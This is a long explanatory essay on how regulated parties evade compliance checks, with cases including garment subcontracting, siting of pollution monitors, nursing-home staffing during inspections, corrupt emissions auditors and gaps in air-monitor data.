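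Unauthorized subcontracting seems to depend partly on each factory's policy. Of the 226 factories, 128 never subcontracted without permission, 26 always did, and 72 did so for some orders. Factories in Bangladesh subcontracted 0.15 percent of orders without permission, compared with 54.5 percent in Vietnam and 52 percent in Cambodia. Bangladesh's rate may have been lower because the Rana Plaza collapse in April 2013, which killed 1,129 people, brought intense scrutiny to the industry, but its factories may also have differed in other ways.

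Several things made subcontracting more likely for a particular order:

- If the factory had subcontracted its previous order, the next was about 31 percentage points more likely to go the same way. One explanation is that a factory with too much work uses subcontractors as an overflow until it catches up. Another is that it decides on batches of similar orders together.
- A price 25 percent below what the factory usually received for that type of product added about 3.3 points.
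- Orders with more time before delivery were more likely to leave the factory, which is the opposite of what one would expect if suppliers subcontracted mainly to meet tight deadlines. These orders tend to be for basic garments, which small informal workshops can make.

Orders for major brands were about eight percentage points less likely to go to an unlisted factory. This fits the penalty condition from the last section, since a well-known brand has more to lose from a disaster and its suppliers may share the loss.

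The study shows that over a third of the orders went to factories outside the population that the building inspections covered. It does not show that inspections pushed the work there. The company applied no penalty and added no inspections during those eight months, and it didn't tell suppliers that it was recording where their orders went, so they had no change in checking to respond to. Unlisted factories are also not necessarily unsafe. Caro and colleagues point out that subcontracting is a sign of higher risk rather than a measure of bad conditions.

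### When more auditing leads to more hiding

A buyer that discovers this will probably want to audit more. In *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, Plambeck and Taylor modelled a supplier that can spend effort either on preventing harm to workers and the environment or on hiding problems from the auditor. More auditing gives the supplier more reason to do both. But a supplier that hides problems well has less need to prevent them, so more auditing can lead to less prevention.

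Suppose an audit would find half of all violations if the supplier hid nothing, but the supplier hides half of them. The buyer's chance of finding any one violation is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The buyer then pays for better audits that would find 80 percent, and the supplier reacts by hiding 80 percent. The chance of discovery falls to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the supplier has less reason to prevent violations than before.

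Whether a real supplier would react so strongly depends on how fast the cost of hiding rises as it hides more. Auditing reduces care under what Plambeck and Taylor call the "backfiring condition", which they show holds whenever the supplier is likely to hide its problems successfully. Penalties for deceiving the auditor can backfire too. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* also extends the argument to unauthorised subcontracting. If a supplier can probably conceal where an order went, more audits may lead it to put effort into concealment instead of keeping the work in the approved factory. Checking could harm workers outside the frame in this way, but Plambeck and Taylor describe the evidence that the condition is common as anecdotal.

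Under the model's backfiring condition, paying a supplier less makes it take more care, because it has less to lose by failing the audit and so less reason to hide things. In the clothing data, however, lower prices went with more subcontracting. Caro and colleagues argue that the condition probably did not hold in their case, since suppliers faced no penalty and openly told the auditors where the work had gone. If so, a buyer needs to know whether its suppliers are hiding anything before it can predict the effect of a price cut or an extra audit.

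### Rivers that are cleaner above the monitoring station

When a monitor is fixed in place, anyone can work out which areas it misses. China measures river pollution at monitoring stations, and the readings affect local officials' political evaluations. A station detects discharges from factories upstream of it but not from those downstream. An official who wants a good reading can therefore be strict with upstream factories and lenient with downstream ones.

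*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares factories just upstream of a monitoring station with factories just downstream. This regression discontinuity design assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, so it attributes any sudden difference at the station to the station itself. *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reports that factories immediately upstream emitted 57 percent less pollution than those downstream. They were also 24 percent less productive, mostly because they had invested in equipment to reduce emissions.

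The productivity gap between factories upstream and downstream of stations appeared only in 2003, when the government announced new targets, so it cannot be explained by a permanent difference between the two sides, such as cleaner factories happening to stand upstream. Officials were also stricter only within a few kilometres upstream, as one would expect if they were trying to improve the reading at the lowest cost.

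This is strong evidence that protection is weaker outside the frame, but much weaker evidence of displacement, because He and colleagues estimate a difference between two sides, which could come from a change on either one. Suppose downstream factories emit 100 tonnes each and upstream ones 43. Both may have emitted 100 before the upstream factories cleaned up, or both may have emitted 80 before some production moved downstream. Only the second would be displacement. Factories further upstream were essentially unaffected, which favours the first explanation, at least for most of the gap.

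Displacement did happen along the Yangtze, on a larger scale. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) found that stricter regulation in some places than others pushed polluting activity upstream. The move probably made things worse overall for people along the river, since what a factory discharges near the source flows past everyone downstream. However, the rules themselves differed from place to place, so the study shows that uneven enforcement can displace pollution but not that gaps in monitoring caused the displacement.

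### Where the air monitors stand

Air monitors raise a similar problem, but someone also has to choose where to put them. In China the central government largely made that choice. *Selective siting or strategic cleaning* (Peng, 2020) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements and found that the areas around monitors gradually became cleaner than their surroundings because they were cleaned up first. This began after China introduced real-time monitoring and public disclosure, which made it almost impossible for local officials to tamper with the data. It seems that some officials, no longer able to fake good readings, cleaned the air near the monitors instead.

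The effect was small, though. Peng estimates that strategic cleaning could account for 5 percent of the fall in fine-particle pollution that the monitors recorded between 2011 and 2017. People away from the monitors may only have had to wait longer for cleaner air. There is no evidence here that the monitors made their air worse.

In the United States, the federal government sets air quality standards but leaves enforcement to state and local regulators, who also design the monitoring networks. The officials who would have to deal with a violation therefore help decide where pollution is measured. Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*, build on earlier evidence that local regulators avoid pollution hotspots when they choose monitoring sites. They found that regulators did this less in high-income and mostly white areas. If that is right, monitoring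 is most likely to miss hotspots near people who already have fewer ways to protect themselves.

The earlier evidence includes monitors in places cleaner than the rest of the county, such as upwind of a major source of pollution. According to Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network*, statistics can show that monitors miss hotspots but not why. Regulators have an obvious motive to choose cleaner sites, since a county that fails the standard faces heavy costs, but they might also pick a site because it has electricity and a cooperative landlord. The reason makes little difference to people who live near an unmonitored hotspot, but it affects the remedy. Clearer siting rules would be enough to correct carelessness, whereas strategic siting is a reason to let someone else choose the sites.

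Badly placed air monitors are evidence of weaker protection, but pollution may also move to unmonitored places or times if polluters respond to the monitoring. *Downwind and Out*, a study of where American power plants are located, lists three reported responses to air monitoring: regulators choose convenient sites for monitors, polluters choose where to build, and polluters choose when to produce. Timing matters because some monitors run only on certain days. If a company avoids a monitor by building a plant elsewhere, the plant brings new pollution to the people who live near that site.

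### Extra samples of drinking water

The party being checked may also take the samples. In the 1990s and 2000s, the American rule on coliform bacteria in drinking water required each water system to test its own supply every month. A system broke the rule if more than one sample tested positive, or more than 5 percent of samples if it took 40 or more.

Suppose a water system has to take 30 samples and two are positive, which is a violation. If it takes another ten and all are clean, two of the 40 samples are positive, which is exactly 5 percent, and the system is no longer in violation even though the water has not changed.

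In *Sampling Out* (2009), Lori Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Sheila Olmstead tested whether water systems take extra samples to avoid violations, using monthly data on more than 500 Massachusetts systems from 1993 to 2003. The systems that stood to gain most from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and a significant number of additional violations would have occurred if every system had taken only the required samples. The extra samples were concentrated where they could prevent a violation. A conscientious operator might also take more samples after a positive result, to find the source of the contamination, but that wouldn't explain this concentration.

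The extra clean samples gave the bad ones less weight, so the supply met the standard on the public record in months when it would have failed on the required samples alone. This is not displacement, because the extra samples didn't make any household's water worse, and it is not quite a case of people missing from the frame either. A regulator can close this loophole by fixing the number and location of the samples in advance and ignoring any others when it calculates the rate.

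### Comparing the frame with an independent list

In nearly all these cases, a regulator could have found who was missing by comparing the sampling frame with a separate list of everyone entitled to the minimum standard. The comparison has to come before any sampling, because a sample drawn from the frame can't reveal who was left out of it.

Under No Child Left Behind, a school missed its target if fewer than 95 percent of its enrolled pupils took the test, however well the others did. The rule limited exemptions but still allowed some. A school that excused three pupils out of 100 to lift its pass rate above a required 70 percent would have tested 97 percent of its pupils and met both requirements.

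The list must also be independent of the allocator. Schools supply the enrolment records, so a pupil whom a school has encouraged to drop out will be missing from both the enrolment list and the test results. Last year's enrolment would be a better list, and a population register would be better still. For air pollution, satellite estimates cover the places between monitors. They are less precise than the monitors, and Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) includes a warning that they are "informed guesses". They are probably good enough for choosing where to put the next monitor, even if a regulator would hesitate to penalise anyone based on them.

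Nobody has a list of all the informal workshops that make clothes. Human Rights Watch has recommended that brands buying from Cambodia include subcontractors' factories in their regular checks, but a brand has to find them first. One way is to compare the quantity of goods delivered with what the listed factories could have produced. In the data of Caro and colleagues, one factory delivered more than three times its monthly capacity in a single month. A simple statistical model also used the company's own records of each factory's past behaviour and the details of the order to predict whether the supplier would subcontract without permission. It was correct for more than 82 percent of later orders. The model relied on auditors' records of where earlier orders went, which the auditors had started keeping only after Rana Plaza.

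Once the regulator has a list of missing cases, it should find out when and why they left the frame. Some exemptions will be legitimate, but removals deserve more suspicion if they cluster just before a test or among the people who are most expensive to serve. The regulator should then check some of the missing cases directly, both to learn how they are doing and to give the allocator a reason to serve them, since their chance of being checked will no longer be zero.

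## Times when no check is expected

A person who is on every list can still go unprotected for most of the year. An inspector who visits a nursing home on Tuesday doesn't see the care given on Sunday, and an air monitor that runs one day in six records nothing on the other five. Conditions for the same resident or neighbourhood can therefore meet the minimum standard on checked days and fall below it on other days.

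The penalty condition applies to days as well as to people. While inspectors are in the building, the probability of a check is close to 1. Once they leave, it drops to almost zero, and it stays there for months if the next inspection is a year away. Treating days differently is also often easier than treating people differently. A school kitchen can cook a better lunch on the day the inspector comes more easily than it can cook two different lunches on the same day.

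### Comparing checked and unchecked days

Researchers can detect this by measuring the same outcome every day and comparing checked days with unchecked ones. Ideally, the measure is independent of the allocator, and the timing of checks is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. For example, if inspectors visit a home because of complaints, they will tend to arrive during its worst weeks, which could hide any improvement the home makes for the inspection.

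As with places, a gap between checked and unchecked times doesn't by itself establish displacement. Suppose a home would provide seven hours of registered nurse cover a day if nobody inspected it, but provides nine on the four days a year when inspectors come. If the home pays for the eight additional hours with overtime, cover on the other 361 days stays at seven hours. The inspectors get a false impression, but no resident gets less care. If the home instead takes the eight hours from the rest of the year, each of the other days loses a little over a minute, which is displacement but far too little for anyone to notice.

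Displacement can be larger when checks are frequent. If a factory moves five tonnes of emissions from each monitored day to the five unmonitored days that follow, each of those days gets an extra tonne.

### Nursing homes during an inspection

American nursing homes have a health inspection about once a year, in which state inspectors spend a few days looking at staffing and care. They can issue citations, which are public findings that the home has broken a rule and may lead to fines. The results also form the core of the home's star rating and affect whether Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, keep paying for its residents. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires the visits to be unannounced.

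Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper, studied what homes do differently around these visits. They used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 for more than 15,000 homes, and records of admissions, discharges and care from 2014 to 2019. They compared the 30 days on either side of an inspection's last day with days between 31 and 100 days away, allowing for differences between homes, years, months and days of the week. (They counted from the last day because the recorded start dates are unreliable.)

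| Outcome | Change on the day of the largest response |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by nurses | Up 10.2 hours, or 8.0 percent |
| Hours worked by nurse assistants | Up 6.6 hours, or 3.4 percent |
| Hours worked by all staff | Up 23.6 hours, or 5.9 percent |
| Admissions | Down 9 percent |
| Temporary discharges | Up 4.3 percent |

Staff hours peaked on the day before the inspection ended. Registered nurses also provided a modestly larger share of nurse hours relative to licensed practical nurses, who have less training. The homes' own employees worked nearly all the extra nursing hours, apparently by taking additional shifts.

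The day after the inspection, staff hours fell to their usual level or slightly below. Admissions and temporary discharges also returned to normal immediately. Vaccination rates had risen too, but they declined more slowly because vaccinated residents stay vaccinated and the rate falls only as new residents arrive.

The homes supply the payroll records, so the records are not fully independent. But false reporting could produce this pattern only if homes exaggerated their staffing specifically during inspections, when inspectors can count the staff. If homes exaggerate more at other times, the true increase during inspections is larger than the recorded one.

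An increase of 5.9 percent is only about a fifth of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it could hide a shortfall in a home just below the minimum. Nurses and assistants together worked about 5 percent more hours. If the minimum were 3.5 hours of nursing per resident per day, and only visiting inspectors checked it, a home that normally provides 3.4 hours would provide almost 3.6 during the inspection with a 5 percent increase. Chen and Dillender measured average hours, not shortfalls, so their results don't show how many homes meet a minimum only during inspections.

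Staffing dipped only slightly below normal just after the inspection, so homes do not seem to have taken the extra hours from those days. They could have spread the cuts over the whole year, but the cut on any one day would then be negligible. The staffing results are therefore good evidence that inspectors see better care than residents usually get, but poor evidence of displacement.

It is unclear how many homes knew that inspectors were coming. Vaccinations and temporary discharges peaked before staffing, which may be a sign that some homes prepared in advance. But when an inspection lasts several days, a home can add staff without any warning by calling them in after the inspectors arrive.

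### Which homes responded most

Staff hours rose more in for-profit homes, in homes with poor previous ratings, and in areas with more competition between homes or more registered nurses per head. For-profit homes and homes with competitors nearby probably have more to gain from a good rating, and a home can add shifts only if it can find people to work them. However, Chen and Dillender examined these characteristics one at a time, so the larger increase in for-profit homes could partly reflect their locations or previous ratings.

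This pattern makes inspection results hardest to trust for the homes most tempted to add staff hours for a visit. Two homes might look the same to inspectors even though one has added many more hours than the other.

### Residents who are away during the inspection

The changes in admissions and discharges also matter because they affect who is present. Inspectors can't examine a resident whom the home sent to hospital two days before they arrived. That resident is out of the sampling frame for the week, like a weak pupil whom a school suspends during the tests.

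Chen and Dillender counted a discharge as temporary if the person returned to a nursing home within two weeks. Nearly all the additional temporary discharges were of people who went to hospital and came back to the same home. The increase was larger among homes affiliated with a hospital, where transfers are presumably easier to arrange.

A home normally has 0.79 admissions and 0.23 temporary discharges a day, so the changes in the table amount to one fewer admission a day for every 14 homes and one more temporary discharge a day for every 100. Over ten days, these changes would reduce the number of residents in a home by less than one. Most of the improvement in staffing per resident therefore came from the additional hours.

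Homes also do not seem to have been hiding their frailest residents. Temporary discharges did not rise more among riskier patients, and admissions fell by similar amounts for patients at high and low risk of dying. Admissions may have fallen partly because staff were busy with the inspectors.

Still, if the inspection prompted an unnecessary transfer to hospital, it made that resident worse off. This is the closest the study comes to finding displacement.

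### What inspections still reveal

Inspection ratings still help tell better homes from worse ones. Chen and Dillender found that going to a home with an above-median rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15 percent. The relationship was stronger among homes that changed their staffing less during inspections. Because sicker patients may choose different homes, they estimated this effect using how much farther each patient lived from the nearest highly rated home than from the nearest poorly rated one. This difference affects which home people choose but should not otherwise affect their survival.

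This is useful to a family choosing between two homes. But a home could rank above all its neighbours during inspections and still, like them, fall below the minimum standard for the rest of the year.

An inspection that uncovers a shortfall can also improve conditions on ordinary days. After a citation for breaking the eight-hour registered nurse rule, homes met the rule on a larger share of days. Chen and Dillender found mixed results across the 14 kinds of citation they examined. Citations tended to work better when the rule was precise or the penalty was large, and they had little effect on nearby uncited homes. A home that brings in enough staff to hide a shortfall avoids the citation, so its residents also miss any lasting improvement the citation would have brought.

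### Air monitors that run one day in six

Air pollution allows a clearer test, because satellites can measure it on days when the monitors are off. Many American monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the national limits, lets some sites sample every third or sixth day, and for years it published the dates in advance.

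Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the areas around 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and because a week has seven days, the monitoring day falls on each day of the week equally often. A regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is therefore hard to explain except as a response to the schedule.

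Where a pollution monitor ran every sixth day, satellite measurements showed 1.6 percent more particle pollution on unmonitored days. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth. The difference was about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

Zou also looked for the same six-day pattern in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. It did not appear around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the schedule but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limits to enforce. Where a one-in-six-day monitor closed, the pattern disappeared, even though the calendar still showed when it would have run.

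The gap depended on how close a county was to breaking the limit. It was over 7 percent when the county's fine-particle readings in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When recent readings were far below the limit, there was no detectable gap. The penalty condition predicts this, since a county with clean air has little to lose from one bad reading.

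### Who responded to the monitoring schedule

Local governments are a more likely cause of the gap than factories. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, and many separate firms would find it hard to coordinate. Local governments have the readings and would face some of the consequences of breaking the limit. They can also issue warnings on days of bad air that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10 percent more likely on monitored days, a difference of about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Warnings therefore probably explain only part of the gap, but the difference is direct evidence that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

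Industry may have contributed too. Large gaps were more common in counties with a high share of jobs in wood-product manufacturing or mining. Wood plants run at roughly 60 percent of capacity, so they can shift production between days more easily than a coal-fired power station that runs around the clock.

### Cleaner monitored days without dirtier unmonitored ones

Zou also used the monitors that closed to test whether pollution moved from one day to another, comparing the air around them with the air around monitors in the same state that stayed open. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and changed little on other days. The estimates become less precise with more statistical controls, but they suggest that monitoring had made some days cleaner without making the rest dirtier. If so, the shortfalls on unmonitored days had not been moved there from monitored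 days.

People living nearby can still lose out, because regulators use the monitor's readings to help decide whether the area must clean up its air. Suppose particles average 9.3 micrograms per cubic metre on unmonitored days and 8.7 on monitored ones, a gap of about 7 percent. The true average is 9.2, above the annual limit of 9 that the EPA set in 2024. But the monitor's average is 8.7, so the area passes and can avoid the controls that would have made every day cleaner.

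### The inspector general's comparison

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made a similar comparison with newer data and found almost the reverse of the earlier results. The office, which audits the agency independently, covered 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. It used estimates of fine particles that combine satellite data, weather data and readings from ground monitors.

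| Monitoring schedule | Increase when unmonitored, 2001–2013 | Increase when offline, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6 percent | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Less than 0.3 percent, not statistically significant | About 9 percent |
| Every day | No detectable gap | About 4 percent |

The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. Zou compared days according to the published calendar, while the EPA Office of Inspector General compared days when a site was actually on or off, including days when it failed to produce a reading. A site that should run every day has no scheduled days off, so the 4 percent cannot be a response to the calendar. It could reflect breakdowns, or officials turning monitors off when they expect bad air. The second possibility is a problem of self-reported data, which the next section covers.

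The newer analysis is also weaker evidence of cause. It compared pollution when monitors were on and off without accounting for other factors. If monitors in dirtier places missed more days, for instance, the air would look worse when monitors were off even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The office also did not exclude wildfires and other exceptional events, and it acknowledges that these problems may make its estimates inaccurate. The pollution estimates draw partly on ground monitors, so they may also change simply because the nearest monitor is off.

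A second analysis avoids some of these problems by comparing each site with itself. It covered 877 sites that were active in 2023, using data from 2016 to 2020. Of the 423 that ran intermittently for at least part of that time, 151 (35.7 percent) had significantly worse air on average when offline. Only 17 had significantly worse air when online. If the differences came from chance variation in the weather, the two numbers should be much closer.

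Of the 609 daily sites, 22 had worse air offline and 24 had worse air online. Because these counts are close, the earlier figure of 4 percent for daily sites seems to be doubtful evidence of a widespread problem.

Together, the two groups contain 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off. Accounting for the gap would move 31 of them, or 18 percent, from meeting the 2024 limit to exceeding it. Those areas may lack pollution controls they should have. But that count depends on the gaps being real and of the estimated size, and some are implausibly large for a response to monitoring. At one California site, the average was 13.49 micrograms higher when the monitor was off, which is more than the annual limit itself. Wildfire smoke seems a more likely explanation than a factory changing its shifts.

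### The case against deliberate avoidance

The EPA Office of Inspector General did not find malicious behaviour at any specific site. Its analyses can identify places that deserve a closer look, but they can't show that anyone there timed emissions to avoid a monitor.

Industry representatives told the EPA that it isn't worthwhile for firms to find out when monitors are running or to change production to suit them. This is plausible for a power station, and perhaps for most firms on most days. It is less convincing for a plant with spare capacity in an area close to the national air pollution limit, and it doesn't address what local governments do. State and local agencies also check whether individual plants comply with their permits, using separate monitoring and reporting requirements, but those checks don't show whether an area's air meets that limit.

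A company that can see monitor readings as they come in may not need to know the monitoring schedule. In 2017 the Texas environmental regulator gave one company access to air monitor data every five minutes. A news organisation later alleged that the company had used the data to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor detected less pollution. Oklahoma gave similar access to one of the same company's plants, then withdrew it after an allegation that a firm was changing its operations to keep readings below the limit. Keeping the monitoring schedule secret would not prevent the alleged conduct.

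The EPA told the inspector general's office that the EPA's own analyses did not support the claims about higher pollution on offline days or about opportunities to exploit the schedule. It did not share those analyses, so they cannot be compared with the published results. The agency still accepted both of the office's recommendations.

Zou's study is better evidence than the newer figures that people respond to monitoring schedules, because it uses the calendar to rule out most other explanations and tests places where no response should occur. The newer figures are more useful for choosing sites to investigate than for estimating how much pollution goes unmeasured.

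### Withdrawing the schedule

The first recommendation was to stop publishing the monitoring calendar, which the EPA had posted online every year since at least 2001. The EPA agreed in December 2024, while the evaluation was still under way. It now gives the dates to state, local and tribal air agencies, and to others who need to know them. An official from the inspector general's office confirmed in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* that the agency had not published the 2025 schedule and had agreed to keep withholding it.

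This may make avoidance harder for some firms, but local governments still have the dates, and they are the group the evidence on warnings implicates. Anyone who knows one date on which a monitor ran can also work out the rest of a regular schedule by counting forward three or six days at a time. A later section discusses whether unpredictable checks would be better.

The second recommendation was to check monitoring sites regularly against satellite data or other alternative measurements. The EPA promised an internal tool for fine particles by January 30, 2026. When Federal News Network asked whether the agency was using such tools, the official said he could not say what it was doing now, but that it had done a similar analysis of missing data in 2022. Such a tool would not depend on keeping the monitoring schedule secret, since a polluter or official who knew the whole schedule would still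 leave a trace in the satellite record.

Daily monitoring removes scheduled gaps, and it is becoming more common. Intermittent sites fell from 58 percent of fine-particle monitoring sites in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023, as agencies adopted monitors that run continuously. Continuous monitors cost more to buy, but the EPA Office of Inspector General puts their average annual cost at $22,456, compared with $41,151 for a filter-based monitor. Daily monitoring for fine particles can now cost less than intermittent monitoring.

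## Compliance data written by the party being checked

A monitor that runs every day leaves no scheduled gap, but someone still has to operate it and report the readings. In the United States, state and local governments do this, and they also bear much of the burden when the readings show a violation. Nursing homes likewise record their own staffing. If nobody checks those records against another source, a home can expect to get away with understaffing on any day, however complete its records look.

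Suppose a nursing home must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours on Sunday but has one for only four. The manager could enter eight hours anyway, or leave Sunday blank and blame a computer fault. If the regulator can check nurse hours against an outside source, the manager could provide all eight and pay for them by cutting something that nobody outside the home reports, such as help with bathing. False entries, missing entries and cuts to unreported items each need a different remedy.

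### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Having an outsider record compliance data prevents false entries only if the outsider has no reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher.

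The penalty condition also applies to an auditor in this position. Suppose a plant's repeat business is worth $500 to the auditor, and the plant will hire somebody else if the auditor reports a violation. If nobody remeasures the emissions, the auditor loses nothing by filing a false report. If the auditor would lose $2,000 when a false report is caught, the regulator has to remeasure emissions at one plant in four before the auditor does as well by reporting honestly as by lying.

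Duflo and colleagues changed these incentives in a two-year field experiment. For one group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had some of their measurements repeated to check them. Plants in this group could no longer pick a lenient auditor or withhold the fee from a strict one, and auditors risked being caught if they lied. The auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants in this group then cut their emissions.

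The cut in emissions matters more for a minimum standard than the honest reports, which alone would only have revealed the shortfalls. The cut suggests that some plants could have polluted less all along but found it cheaper to file a false report. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so a regulator that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result.

An unusual number of readings just inside a limit is a useful warning sign of false reporting. A nursing home regulator could look for an unusual number of days with exactly eight reported nurse hours. But a home that schedules exactly the shift the law requires will show the same pattern in accurate records, so the regulator needs an independent measurement to distinguish them from false ones.

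### Nursing-home staffing before and after payroll data

Until April 2018, Medicare rated staffing at American nursing homes using unverified figures that the homes themselves reported for the two weeks before an inspection. It then switched to daily records from the Payroll-Based Journal, which let researchers compare the two sets of figures for the same homes.

In 2019, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared nursing homes' self-reported staffing with payroll records, using data from 15,399 homes between April 2017 and March 2018. Seventy percent of homes had claimed more direct-care staff under the old self-reporting system than their payroll records showed, according to McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. The gap was largest in for-profit homes and smallest in government-run ones. A separate KFF Health News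 analysis, *‘Like A Ghost Town’*, also found that staffing was lower in the payroll records than in the earlier reports for seven homes out of ten, by an average of 12 percent.

Some of this gap may come from real increases in staffing rather than false entries. Grabowski told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the gap probably reflected both the switch from self-report to payroll data and unusually high staffing around inspections. In the inspection study from the last section, total staff hours rose by 5.9 percent at their peak. Homes may have added more hours when their ratings depended on staffing in that fortnight.

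The two systems also count hours differently. Industry groups pointed out that the payroll system deducts a 30-minute meal break and may leave out hours over 40 a week worked by salaried staff. Half an hour is about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift, so meal breaks and staff actually added during inspections could account for much of a 12 percent gap. The rule on salaried staff probably matters less, because four out of five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour. Neither rule obviously explains why for-profit homes had the largest discrepancy, although those homes also add more staff during inspections.

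An older analysis by the Center for Public Integrity, *Analysis shows widespread discrepancies in staffing levels reported by nursing homes*, compared the staffing figures on Medicare's public website with the homes' cost reports to Medicare. More than 80 percent of homes had higher registered-nurse staffing on the website, and in more than a quarter the website figure was at least double. This gap is harder to explain innocently because meal breaks and a few additional shifts cannot produce a doubling, though the two reports may classify nurses differently. The homes supply both sets of figures, so comparing self-reports can expose a problem if the homes file them for different purposes.

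### What regulators do with the payroll data

Homes still submit the payroll data themselves, but a false entry is harder to sustain when it has to match the wages the home paid. In *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing*, which mainly covered data from 2018 and 2019, the health department's inspector general said CMS had a robust process for keeping the figures reliable. But the inspector general's 2026 audit found that homes could not support about 5 percent of the nurse hours they reported.

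The regulator also has to act on good data for them to protect anyone. The inspector general found in 2025 that CMS alerts state inspectors only to days with no registered nurse at all, so a home can avoid an alert by having one in for a single hour. CMS also identifies homes with a one-star staffing rating but does not explain what is wrong with their staffing. Some states wanted to know, for example, whether a home was short of nurse aides.

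According to *OIG Urges More Action on Nursing Home Staffing Data* (LAO, 2025), CMS resisted listing every home below eight hours because more analysis and reporting would overburden state inspectors. HHS OIG still classes its recommendation to list them as open and expects an update in March 2027.

This weak enforcement may be one reason why homes report so many bad days. A manager has little reason to falsify a Sunday entry of three hours if reporting it brings no penalty. If CMS fined homes based on these entries, more nurses would probably work on Sundays, but more managers would also be tempted to lie. CMS would then need to audit the entries more heavily.

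### Monitors that stop when officials expect bad air

An allocator may be able to leave data out instead of entering a false number. In September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days as political revenge. A pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from September 6 to 18, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so its timing alone is weak evidence that it was deliberate.

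Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used several years of records to compare the monitor's output around 21 public air-quality alerts with its output at other times. Local agencies issue these alerts when they forecast unhealthy air, so their dates show when officials expected high readings. The monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of days. The rate was 10 percentage points lower in the week centred on an alert, and almost 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, they moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. A difference as large as the real one appeared in 1.4 percent of these trials.

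Mu and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, all of which should have run every day, either year-round or in season. At a 5 percent threshold, about 68 monitors would be flagged by chance, but the test flagged about 159, or 11.7 percent. Some of these are probably false alarms, but chance can't explain the total. The excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts, not from ones that gained it.

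The flagged monitors also cluster geographically, which random breakdowns would not do. Fourteen metropolitan areas contain 60 percent of them, including Phoenix, where 23 of 86 monitors were flagged. Chicago and Philadelphia have many monitors, but very few were flagged. Monitors in counties that were violating federal air standards were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, as one would expect if officials were trying to avoid penalties.

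EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bout of pollution. This could account for some gaps before an alert. But an agency preparing its monitor for high pollution would presumably have it running when the pollution was expected, and in Jersey City the data were most often missing on the alert day and the day before. Weather doesn't seem to explain the gaps either, since several statistical models could not predict missing readings from it.

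Even if none of the gaps were deliberate, the record would understate pollution. Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors to estimate what the flagged fine-particle monitors would have recorded on the missing days. About 23 percent of those days would have been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and 2.7 percent above the daily limit of 35. At the other monitors, pollution was similar on missing and recorded days. They estimated that the missing data led to 7.6 avoidable deaths a year for each flagged monitor. This figure is very rough because it is the product of several estimates, including one of how often an extra day over the limit would have led regulators to act.

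The EPA's preliminary analysis, presented in 2022, also suggests that the problem is local. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the monitoring system as a whole was no more likely to miss data when pollution was high. But 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were missing a larger share of readings on high-pollution days than on other days.

### The 75 percent rule and the codes for missing data

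State and local agencies generally have to report at least 75 percent of their scheduled readings. The EPA leaves the missing days out of its calculations, in effect assuming they were like the recorded ones. Suppose the limit is an average of 9, and a 90-day quarter has 80 days at 8 and 10 days at 20. The true average is 9.3, which is a violation. If the agency skips the 10 bad days, the recorded average drops to 8, and it has still reported 89 percent of its readings. It could skip another 12 days and still meet the 75 percent requirement.

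An agency gains by choosing the right days to miss, but skipping more than a quarter of the readings brings little additional benefit. An area with too few readings counts as "unclassifiable", which in practice the EPA treats the same as meeting the standard. But if the available data point to a violation, the EPA can act on as few as 11 fine-particle readings in a quarter.

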